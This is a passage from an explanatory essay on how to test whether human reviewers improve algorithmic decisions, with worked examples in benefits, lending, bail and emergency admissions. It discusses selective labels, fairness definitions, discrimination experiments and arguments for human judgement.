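An agency can't simply send half its claimants decisions that nobody has reviewed. In the EU, it would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act's duty to assign overseers will be a further obstacle once it applies. The UK's looser rules would make such a trial easier to run lawfully.

Some designs avoid the problem because they don't withhold human review from anyone. An audit of overrides is one, and a silent system is another, since an official still makes every decision. In Dane County, every defendant had a human judge whether or not the judge saw the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues say their design works even where the law requires a human to make the final decision. The drawback is that the software-only result is uncertain wherever the software's decision would have changed what happened next.

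The ethical objection to withholding review is that an eligible claimant might lose a payment that a reviewer would have saved. This is serious if the agency already has good evidence that review works. If it doesn't, the reviewed group might be the one that suffers, as it would with the reviewer who raised the agency's errors from 500 to 600. Withholding review before anyone has looked at a claim is also easier to defend than blocking an override, as Zalando did, because once an official has found a family eligible, the agency can't reasonably refuse to pay them for the sake of an experiment.

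The agency can reduce the risk by testing first where mistakes do little harm. It could skip review when the system recommends payment and keep it for every refusal, though the results would then apply only to payments. It could also have officials check unreviewed decisions soon afterwards. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a medical chatbot, Mo, whose replies a doctor must rate within 15 minutes. A similar check on benefit decisions within a day or two would let the agency correct a wrongful refusal before the claimant's rent is due.

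### From published averages to one office

In the 2024 meta-analysis, 97.7 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments, not chance. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor prediction for any one workplace. The most useful clue is probably whether the software alone is better than the people alone. If a benefits agency's officials would make 800 errors without the software and the software would make 500 without them, the experiments give some reason to expect that human review will do harm.

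Experiments are not strong evidence of whether an overseer improves decisions, because a benefits official may know things that participants in an experiment don't. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, argues that experiments with online crowdworkers often miss the knowledge of real decision-makers and the complexity of the institutions they work in. For example, an official can phone an employer about a strange payslip, while a participant sees only what is on the screen. But officials also face pressure from queues and managers, which most laboratory experiments leave out.

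Field experiments are closer to real work, but *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that there are still few good ones.

Even within one office, how much reviewers improve decisions depends on how managers run the review. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. If an agency finds that its reviewers don't improve decisions, it should therefore try changing their instructions, information or workload before it gives up on review, and audit a new set of overrides after each change.

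## What if the results of some decisions are never seen?

To audit an override, somebody has to find out how the software's recommendation would have turned out. In a benefits office, investigators can reopen the file and check whether the claimant was eligible. A bank can't do this for a loan it refused, because the applicant never had the chance to repay it or default.

Suppose a bank's software recommends approving 1,000 loan applications, and a reviewer approves 900 and refuses 100. Of the 900 borrowers, 90 default. Nobody will ever learn how many of the 100 refused applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because the decision selects which cases have outcomes ("labels") that can be seen. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as evaluating a decision process with data from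 that same process. The selective labels problem is also why Ben-Michael and colleagues could give only a range for the software-only results in Dane County.

Missing outcomes are a problem for only one kind of override, in which the reviewer refuses a loan that the software would have approved. If the software recommends refusal and the reviewer approves the loan anyway, the bank will see whether the borrower repays. If both refuse, the outcome is missing but doesn't matter, because the reviewer changed nothing.

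### What the bank can learn from its log

Suppose the bank earns $500 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $2,000 on each default. Refusing an applicant is then worthwhile only if the chance of default is above 20 percent. The effect of the 100 refusals depends entirely on a number that isn't in the log:

| Defaults if the 100 had received loans | Effect of the refusals on profit |
|---|---|
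| 0 | −$50,000 |
| 10 | −$25,000 |
| 20 | none |
| 30 | +$25,000 |
| 100 | +$200,000 |

Without further assumptions, the reviewer's value added could be anywhere from −$50 to +$200 per application. The bank might reasonably assume that the people the reviewer refused were at least as risky as the people the reviewer approved, 10 percent of whom defaulted. Under that assumption, the loss is at most $25,000, but the reviewer could still be helping or harming. The reviewer adds value only if the applicants they refuse would default at more than twice the rate of those they approve.

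The range is narrower when the reviewer overrides fewer decisions. With only 10 refusals, it would run from a loss of $5,000 to a gain of $20,000, and the bank might decide that the answer isn't worth paying for.

### Looking at similar applicants

One way to estimate how often refused applicants would have defaulted is to look at approved borrowers with the same income, debts and credit history. This works only if the reviewer knew nothing relevant that isn't in the records. For example, a reviewer who phoned an employer and learned that the applicant was about to lose their job had a good reason to refuse, but the applicant's records look just like those of someone who got a loan. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden factors leads to misleading evaluations, and notes that many existing methods assume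 there are none.

The shortcut also works only if every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. If the reviewer refuses everyone who already has three loans, the bank has no borrowers of that kind to study. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because the people whom experts find easiest to refuse never appear in the data. The method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs both assumptions to give a single estimate. It gives only partial results when the decision-maker sees more than the records contain.

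### Lending to some of them anyway

The bank could instead lend to some of the people the reviewer refused. If it picks them at random after the reviewer has decided, their default rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate for everyone the reviewer refused, no matter what the reviewer knew. This works only if the bank treats these borrowers like any others and the reviewer doesn't become careless because a refusal is no longer final.

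To estimate a default rate near 20 percent to within 5 percentage points, the bank needs about 246 such loans. If the 1,000 applications are a month's work and the bank lends to half of the people refused, making them takes about five months, plus the time borrowers take to default. If 30 percent of these borrowers default, the bank also loses an average of $250 per loan, or about $61,500 in all. Some of the borrowers will end up with debts they can't pay, a harm that doesn't appear in the bank's accounts.

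### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

A court can hardly release people at random after a judge has decided they are dangerous. Researchers who study courts therefore look for judges who receive similar cases but release different numbers of people.

The bank can do the same with its reviewers. Suppose it assigns applications at random, and a stricter colleague receives another 1,000 that the software would approve. The colleague approves 700, and 56 of those borrowers default. The colleague's loans earn the bank $210,000 and the reviewer's earn $225,000, so the more lenient reviewer did better. The bank still doesn't know whether any refused applicant would have repaid.

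This doesn't show whether the reviewer did better than the software alone. The bank could find out by comparing the reviewer with a third colleague who approved everything the software recommended, but without one it has to extrapolate. The default rate was 8 percent when a reviewer approved 70 percent of applications and 10 percent when a reviewer approved 90 percent. A straight line through these points reaches 11 percent at full approval, or 110 defaults in 1,000 loans. That would mean 20 of the 100 people refused by the reviewer who approved 90 percent would have defaulted, and the refusals made no difference to profit. If the bank instead fits a straight line to the number of defaults, it gets 107, which would mean the refusals lost $7,500.

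Chance affects the estimate even more than the choice of line does. With two reviewers and 2,000 applications, the estimate of 110 could easily be off by 30 in either direction. The method needs many reviewers and a very large number of cases. It works best when some reviewers approve nearly everybody, because then the line doesn't have to extend far.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) proposed another way to use differences in leniency, called contraction. It starts with the most lenient reviewer, whose decisions leave the fewest outcomes unseen. At the bank, the software would rank this reviewer's 900 loans by risk and remove the riskiest 200, which leaves 700, the same number the strict colleague approved. The bank knows what happened to all 700. If 49 of them defaulted (7 percent, compared with the colleague's 8 percent), the software was better than the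 colleague at choosing whom to turn away.

Contraction works even if reviewers know things that aren't in the records, as long as the reviewers receive similar cases. But it can't evaluate the software at a higher approval rate than the most lenient reviewer's. It also leaves that reviewer's 100 refusals in place, though the software alone would have approved those applicants. The bank can therefore use contraction to judge the strict colleague but not the lenient reviewer.

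### Sixty-two bail judges

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used a similar comparison to study bail and found that an algorithm can substantially outperform judges working alone. Angelova and colleagues built on both studies to examine judges who see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

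The city's algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release. They worked in rotating shifts, so among defendants whose cases came up at similar times, chance largely determined which judge each one got.

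A judge who detains more people than the algorithm recommends may simply be more cautious. To separate caution from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they compared those defendants with the 80 percent the algorithm rated safest. Some people in the algorithm's group had been detained, so their outcomes were missing. To estimate these outcomes, the researchers took all defendants below a given risk score and plotted each judge's release rate in that group against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100 percent, and repeated this for other scores.

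Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69 percent of all judges had a higher misconduct rate than if they had released the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

The extrapolation also suggested, strangely, that the detained defendants were less risky than the released ones. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 percent missed court or were arrested again, but the estimate for all defendants, had everyone been released, was only 14.7 percent. This implies that about 9 percent of the detained defendants would have missed court or been arrested again. The margin of error is wide enough that they could instead have been slightly riskier than the released defendants. Releasing everybody would still have raised the total number of missed hearings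 and arrests, from roughly 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

These findings depend heavily on assuming that the line continues straight. When Angelova and colleagues assumed nothing about the detained defendants and didn't use the random assignment of judges, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent. But they didn't have to extend the line far, because at the lower risk scores there was generally at least one judge who released everyone. When they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse.

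### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in experience, politics, race or gender. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Both groups used the algorithm's own inputs, such as prior arrests, in much the same way.

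They differed in how they used everything else. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither predicts misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people with aggravating factors in their reports, which do predict it. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

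Misconduct rates were about 3.5 points higher than the algorithm's for the weaker judges and 1.5 points lower for the better ones, so the average of 2.4 points describes neither group. Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the weaker group only if there was at least a 90 percent probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, so the better group probably includes some judges who also did worse.

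An average can hide large differences between reviewers. Suppose that ten of the bank's reviewers each refuse 100 people. For nine of them, 15 percent of those people would have defaulted, and for the tenth, 45 percent. The average is 18 percent, so the refusals lose money overall. The bank would gain $50,000 by ending review, but it would gain $112,500 by keeping only the tenth reviewer's refusals.

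It is difficult to measure how well an individual reviewer performs. Angelova and colleagues had hundreds of cases per judge, but they say their estimates for individual judges are generally still too imprecise to show this. The differences between judges do seem to last, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second. A bank could therefore use several years of results to decide which reviewers to retrain or restrict, but it shouldn't fire a reviewer because of one bad quarter.

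### Does the expert know something the software doesn't?

The better judges seem to have had useful information that the algorithm lacked. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for this. Let *X* be the information available to the software, *Ŷ* the expert's prediction and *Y* what actually happens. If the expert adds nothing, then among cases with the same *X*, the expert's prediction is unrelated to the outcome:

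*Y* ⫫ *Ŷ* | *X*

To test this, the researchers look for pairs of cases that are identical in *X* and swap the expert's two decisions. If the expert knows nothing extra, a swap is as likely to improve the decisions as to make them worse. If swaps nearly always make them worse, the expert could tell apart cases that have identical data in the software.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Emergency doctors decided whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine facts about the patient, such as pulse and blood pressure, but leaves out others that matter, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died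 or returned to hospital within that time.

Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions between the two patients would have made the decisions worse in 42 pairs, better in 2, and no different in the rest. A split of 42 to 2 is almost impossible by chance, so the doctors very probably knew something that the score didn't capture.

Selective labels are less of a problem here than in bail decisions, because the hospitals could see whether a discharged patient came back. But Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't account for decisions that affect the outcome. An admitted patient might receive a treatment that nobody would have given them at home, which would make the admission look correct. This could explain some of the 42.

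### Why extra information isn't enough

The same doctors were less accurate overall than a simple rule based on the score:

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
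| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

An expert can have good information and use it badly. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome that depends on two quantities, *X* and *U*. The software has the exact value of *X* but no information about *U*. The expert sees both but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and adds some random error. The software can still predict better, despite lacking *U*, because the expert ignores so much of the information in *X*.

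A loan reviewer could pass the test in the same way. The reviewer might phone employers and learn that a few applicants are about to lose their jobs, but also dislike untidy handwriting and refuse many more applicants who would have repaid. The test would detect the useful phone calls, and the bank would still lose money. The bank would do better to record what employers say and give that to the software than to let the reviewer override it freely.

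It is also not obvious that the doctors decided badly. In 1,000 patients, admitting everyone with a score above 1 would avoid roughly 50 of the doctors' unnecessary admissions, but send home about four more people who needed care. Counting correct decisions treats these two mistakes as equally bad, which few doctors would do. If missing someone who needs care is more than about 12 times as harmful as an unnecessary admission, the doctors' decisions were better. The true ratio could be quite different, because these figures come from rounded percentages.

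### When the reviewer had another aim

A reviewer who scores poorly on one measure may have been trying to achieve something else. A bank that measures only profit will give a low score to a reviewer who refuses loans that families would repay in full but that would leave them unable to pay for heating. A judge might release a riskier defendant because the defendant cares for young children. If these aims are legitimate, evaluators would be wrong to treat the different goal as a lack of skill.

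Angelova and colleagues examined this objection, and it excuses few of the judges they studied. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests. General leniency can't explain the results either, because the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Some judges may have cared mostly about serious crimes and tolerated missed hearings, but 91 percent still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Others may have cared about racial fairness, and about a third of the judges did produce smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants than the algorithm did. But the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so the less accurate ones were not generally giving up accuracy for fairness.

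The researchers also compared the judges with the algorithm within groups of defendants of similar race, age, education or severity of charge. For example, a judge who deliberately favoured young defendants might look inaccurate overall but should look better when only young defendants are compared. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. These comparisons still can't account for aims that aren't recorded, such as sympathy for one defendant's family. A new arrest is also an imperfect measure of a new crime.

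Some omitted aims, such as protecting one's career, make an overseer look worse once they are known, because they don't justify jailing someone. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 percent. The results are consistent with judges feeling safer from blame when an algorithm has recommended release.

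The objection is much stronger where the law gives the overseer several aims. Angelova and colleagues note that judges may consider more than risk when sentencing, and that college admissions officers also have several goals. Evaluating judges only by reoffending, or admissions officers only by grades, would be unfair.

Even then, the overseer's explanation should fit the decisions. If the loan reviewer says that the 100 refusals protected families from hardship, the bank can calculate how much money each applicant would have had left after the repayments. This requires only the application forms, so the bank doesn't need to know whether the refused applicants would have repaid. If the refused applicants would have had as much left as the approved ones, protecting families from hardship probably wasn't the reason for the refusals.

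## How can goals without a correct answer be checked?

A bank can use its application forms to test whether a reviewer was protecting families from hardship. It is harder to test whether a reviewer treats people fairly, gives honest reasons, respects their dignity or ensures that someone is accountable for the result, because investigators can't look up the right answer in a file. They can still collect evidence, but a reviewer can do well on most of it and fail at the goal.

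### Why one file can't show a gap between groups

Suppose that 8,000 of the benefits agency's 10,000 claims come from citizens and 2,000 from migrants, and that the software is bad at reading foreign payslips. Of the eligible claimants, 6,600 are citizens and 1,500 are migrants. The software wrongly recommends refusing 165 of these citizens (2.5 percent) and 135 of these migrants (9 percent).

A reviewer who handles 200 claims a day would receive about three wrongful refusals of citizens and three of migrants. Even if the reviewer noticed all six, the errors would seem to affect both groups equally. The gap appears only when somebody divides each group's errors by the number of eligible people in that group, which no single file contains.

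Careful review may not close the gap either. If the reviewer corrects 60 percent of the wrongful refusals in each group, 66 citizens and 54 migrants still lose their payments. The reviewer has met the agency's target of at most 120 wrongful refusals and has been equally careful with both groups, but eligible migrants are still 3.6 times as likely as eligible citizens to be refused.

To find such a gap, investigators have to reopen a random sample of claims from each group. About 200 eligible people per group would usually reveal the software's original gap. Detecting a difference between rates of 1 percent and 2 percent would take about 2,300 per group. That is more than the number of eligible migrants, so a small agency may never be able to rule out a modest difference.

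Another approach checks whether the software treats similar individuals alike. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a program that monitors a running system's inputs and outputs for unfairness towards individuals. Someone who sees one case at a time can act on its findings. But the program examines only the software, so it would miss an official turning a fair recommendation into an unfair decision.

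The agency could test the officials by planting pairs of claims that differ only in name and nationality, and giving the two claims in each pair to different reviewers. Over many pairs, this would show whether officials treat the same facts differently. The test would miss unfairness in the rules themselves, such as a demand for documents that migrants find harder to get.

### One set of overrides, three verdicts

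Now suppose that a second reviewer corrects 99 wrongful refusals of citizens and 120 of migrants, and changes nothing else. The software also wrongly pays 140 citizens and 60 migrants, and these payments go through. Whether the final decisions are fair depends on the definition:

| Definition of fairness | Citizens | Migrants | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible people in both groups run the same risk of refusal | 1% | 1% | Fair |
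| The agency pays the same share of claimants in both groups | 83% | 77% | Unfair to migrants |
| The same share of refusals is wrong in both groups | 5.0% | 3.3% | Unfair to citizens |

Even an agency that made no mistakes would fail the second test, because 82.5 percent of citizens who claim benefits are eligible, compared with 75 percent of migrants who claim them. That is a good reason to reject the test here. It would make more sense in hiring, where the usual measures of merit may reflect past discrimination. The other two definitions are both reasonable for a benefits office, and the agency can't tell from the reviewer's results which one it should prefer.

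Langer and colleagues point out that without a concrete standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can justify its choice in hindsight as the best one possible. An agency that waits for its results can pick a definition it already satisfies. It should therefore choose a definition beforehand, explain why, and publish the figures for the other definitions as well.

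### Professionals with fair and unfair advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a large experiment by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, on whether human overseers prevent discrimination. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and played a game in which they received a loan, invested it at a profit and decided how much to pay back.

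The researchers used this data to train two kinds of model that predicted who would perform well. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left both out.

In the main experiment, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 had no software, 474 saw recommendations from a fair model, and 477 saw them from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

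Without software, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic model, their choices turned against women and Italians. Despite the warning, they were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

Blind trust doesn't explain this result. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. Their own preferences influenced their choices just as much with either model as without one. Overseers can therefore ignore much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias.

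The setting was artificial, since the professionals never met the applicants and adding numbers quickly is a poor substitute for doing a job. The generic models also predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 91 percent compared with 85), so people whose pay depended on performance had a reason to follow them. Real employers create similar incentives, though. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

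*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (JRC, EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Its experiment supports this for people who choose between applicants one pair at a time. It didn't test overseers who could see the overall results for men and women, who might do better. The researchers found the bias by pooling nearly 17,000 choices, and no professional could have noticed it in a set of 12 choices.

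The JRC's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the outcomes of decisions people make with AI. Testing only the software for bias would have missed the professionals' preference for German applicants, which remained when they used the fair model.

### Reasons that fit the file

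If the reviewer's goal is to give claimants honest reasons, an investigator can start by checking whether each fact in a refusal letter is in the file, is correct, and matters under the agency's rules. This exposes invented reasons and standard phrases pasted into the wrong letter, but it doesn't show that the stated facts decided the case.

A reviewer's other decisions can help check the reasons they give. Suppose a reviewer gives a missing rental contract as the reason for 40 refusals, but paid 160 other people who had no contract either. The missing contract can't be the whole explanation, so the investigator should look for something else the 40 have in common.

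Blind second review is another source of evidence. The agency gives a random sample of files to a second official, who sees neither the software's recommendation nor the first official's decision. The second official decides each claim and writes down reasons, and an investigator compares the two officials' decisions and reasons.

The share of claims on which they agree can be misleading. If both officials pay 80 percent of claims, they would agree on 68 percent of them even if each decided at random. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

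*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. If the officials agree on 90 percent of claims, *κ* is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69, which means they achieved about 69 percent of the agreement possible beyond chance.

The investigator should compare the reasons as well as the decisions. Two officials might refuse the same claimant, one because of undeclared income and the other because of a late form. They would count as agreeing if only their decisions were compared, but the explanation in the claimant's letter would depend on which official handled the case. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, since a rule that leaves room for judgement can have two defensible answers.

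Agreement can come from a shared bias. In the JRC experiment, German professionals said they preferred German applicants, and Italians preferred Italians. Two German reviewers working independently could choose the same German applicant because nationality influenced them both. Software trained on their past decisions might agree too.

The agency can choose second reviewers from different backgrounds. It can also hide names and nationalities from some of them and see whether agreement falls, but this achieves little if other details in the file, such as a payslip in Polish, suggest the person's nationality.

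A more basic difficulty is that people may write their reasons to fit a decision they have already made. Before choosing anybody, the professionals in the JRC experiment rated the importance of six characteristics. They rated gender lowest, but it still affected their choices. They weren't necessarily lying, because a characteristic of low importance can still decide a close choice, and people don't always know what has influenced them. A manager who picked a man could have cited his interview score as the reason, and that score would have been in the file.

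A recommendation can't shape officials' reasons if they write them down before seeing it. But they may still have formed a first impression from a name and then looked for facts to support it. A record of what they wrote and when can't rule this out.

An accurate reason is useful to a claimant even if it was not the official's real motive. A claimant who reads that the agency refused them because of undeclared income can send in a bank statement. The agency can therefore verify that its reasons are accurate, relevant and specific enough to contest, but it should not claim to have verified that they are sincere.

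### If the software never made a mistake

Even if the software became so accurate that no reviewer could improve on it, many people would still want a human to decide whether a family loses its income. *Better Together*, an article on human oversight under the AI Act, treats empathy as a dimension of fairness alongside non-discrimination, and comparing error rates would not measure empathy.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human decisions on the basis of equality between citizens rather than accuracy. They expect the argument that people catch a machine's errors to "wear thin" as technology improves. In a democracy, they say, people who make decisions should also be subject to the effects of such decisions, and it should always be possible for the decision-maker and the person affected to change places. They call this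 role-reversibility.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. The juror and the defendant could swap roles in another case, so the verdict is something that citizens do to one another under rules they have imposed on themselves. A computer can't go to prison, so it can't take part in this relationship however good its verdicts are. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges once robots can also be defendants.

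Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, a website on legal scholarship, also applies the idea to administration. He argues that a bureaucracy owes people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what it is like to lose benefits. By this argument, even if perfect software correctly refused a claim, the claimant would have a legitimate complaint if nobody who could have been in their position had considered the case.

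In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. This argument is most persuasive where the decision-maker has discretion, as a sentencing judge does, and less so for an official who applies a fixed income limit and therefore cannot show mercy.

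Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. If so, it may be necessary only as long as judges are human. The roles may also be less reversible in practice, since an official with a secure salary may never need to claim benefits. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that the official is still subject to the same law, but that is a weaker bond than the one between jurors and defendants.

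### A clerk who can't say yes

An agency could not satisfy this argument just by putting a person at the counter. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) explain why in *Strange Loops*, where they separate whether a human is in control of a decision from whether a human appears to be. When a person appears to be in control but isn't, they call it "skeuomorphic humanity", after the design term for a feature that survives only as decoration, such as the shutter click on a phone camera.

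Their example is a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who refuses to register a car because the proof of insurance is on a phone instead of on paper, and who says there are no exceptions. The clerk is human and could easily be in the driver's position next week, but has no power over the result. Role-reversibility concerns the person who exercises judgement, so the clerk's presence does not provide it.

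Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that this arrangement can be worse than openly automating the decision. The driver spends time and emotion on someone who could never have helped, and the public finds it harder to debate whether a machine should make such decisions. They accept that a human presence has some value of its own. Many people would rather hear a grave diagnosis from a doctor in the room, even if software made the diagnosis. An agency can pursue that courtesy as a goal, as long as it doesn't describe the messenger as the decision-maker.

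An evaluator who wants evidence of dignity can therefore check whether the claimant had a hearing, and whether the official who heard them also made the decision. Pasquale cites an old American case, *Morgan v. United States*, for the rule that whoever hears a claim must also decide it. The evaluator can also look for claims where something the claimant said changed the result. If there are none in 1,000 interviews, the official may be in the same position as the clerk.

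This evidence would miss a lot, because an official could listen, have full authority, change some decisions and still humiliate people. Recordings or observers can catch open rudeness, though officials will probably behave better when they know they are being watched or recorded. Surveys can show how claimants felt, but a sympathetic clerk with no authority might score very well.

### Tracing a refusal to a person

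*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a test for accountability called tracing. A system passes if its behaviour can be traced to an identifiable person who understood it and could influence it. India used Aadhaar, its national biometric identity scheme, to control access to subsidised food. That system failed the test because no identifiable person bore effective responsibility when a ration shop turned someone away.

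The benefits agency could select 50 wrongful refusals at random. For each one, an investigator would ask who could have prevented it, whether that person had the information and time to do so, and whether they have since had to explain what happened. The result is the share of refusals for which the investigator finds somebody who meets all of these conditions.

The person responsible will often not be the reviewer. If the software misreads foreign payslips and the reviewer has two minutes for each claim, responsibility may lie with the manager who set the workload or the team that approved the software. The investigator should use documents from before the refusal, because an organisation under pressure can always name somebody afterwards.

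People can also blame the machine. Pasquale cites a warning by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that companies could use robots as "liability shields" if the law treated robots as persons, since nobody can really punish a robot. An agency that answers every complaint with "the system made an error" shields itself in much the same way, without any change in the law.

Tracing shows whether someone was in a position to answer for a decision, but not whether the consequences were fair or whether the agency changed anything as a result.

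### What appeals reveal, and about whom

Appeals are useful but limited evidence for all four goals. The people affected start them, and someone other than the reviewer usually decides them, but few people appeal, and those who do are not typical.

The first reviewer left 120 wrongful refusals in place alongside 1,700 correct ones. If 10 percent of the wrongly refused people appeal and 2 percent of the correctly refused do, and the appeal body always decides correctly, it will receive 46 appeals and allow 12.

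A critic could accurately point out that 26 percent of appeals succeed, which is about four times the true share of refusals that are wrong (6.6 percent). The agency could reply, also accurately, that it had to reverse only 12 decisions in 10,000 claims, which is a tenth of the wrongful refusals.

Appeals can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose that 10 of the 12 successful appeals come from the 66 wrongly refused citizens and only two from the 54 wrongly refused migrants, who may fear that appealing would endanger their residence permits. That is about 1.5 successful appeals per 1,000 eligible citizens and 1.3 per 1,000 eligible migrants. The agency would seem to treat the groups about equally, although eligible migrants are 3.6 times as likely to be wrongly refused. Appeals would also miss nearly all of the 200 wrongful payments, because hardly anybody would appeal against one.

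A fall in the number of appeals is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that decisions have improved or that a longer form has deterred people from appealing. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe the powerless human at the counter as a "bait-and-switch" that calms people without offering them a real remedy. An agency that hired friendlier clerks might therefore receive fewer complaints without making fewer mistakes.

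To correct for this bias, investigators can reopen a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If they reopen 200, they can expect to find about 12 wrongful ones, as many as all the appeals revealed. They can then compare the groups without depending on who was willing to complain.

Complaints are still worth reading individually, because they describe things a file leaves out, such as an official who laughed at a claimant's accent. One credible complaint like this is enough reason to look at how the official treats other people, even though it can't show how common the problem is.

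The appeal can also become a formality, and the agency can't tell whether it has from a high rate of confirmed decisions. It can test this with the blind second review it uses for first decisions, giving some of the appeals to another official who doesn't know how the first official decided.

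## Who should prove that oversight works, and what follows if it does not?

There is a good case for making the agency produce the evidence that oversight works. It chose the software, sets the reviewers' workload and keeps the logs. It can also reopen 1,000 files to check whether anyone read them, which a refused claimant who suspects that nobody read their own file can't do. People disagree more about what evidence to require and how much the agency should have to spend on it.

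### Checklists and tests

Langer and colleagues describe two extremes. At one, an auditor works through a checklist of items such as training records and stop buttons, which is cheap but may certify oversight that doesn't work. Someone could also always add another item to the list, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. Nobody has settled how often an auditor should repeat the audit, or whether evidence of failure should trigger a new one.

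At the other extreme, researchers test whether overseers catch errors. These tests require people who know how to run them, and the results may not apply in another office, or in the same office after its software or staff changes. Some questions, such as which kind of explanation helps overseers most, may take many studies to answer.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. That would save money, but it could miss the worst cases. An agency with trained staff, a working override and a manageable queue would clearly pass the checklist and so skip the test, even though its reviewers may still miss most errors. It makes more sense to treat a failed checklist as conclusive and go on to the test only after a pass. If the override button doesn't work, for example, the agency should repair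 it before paying for a study.

### Green's case for putting the burden on agencies

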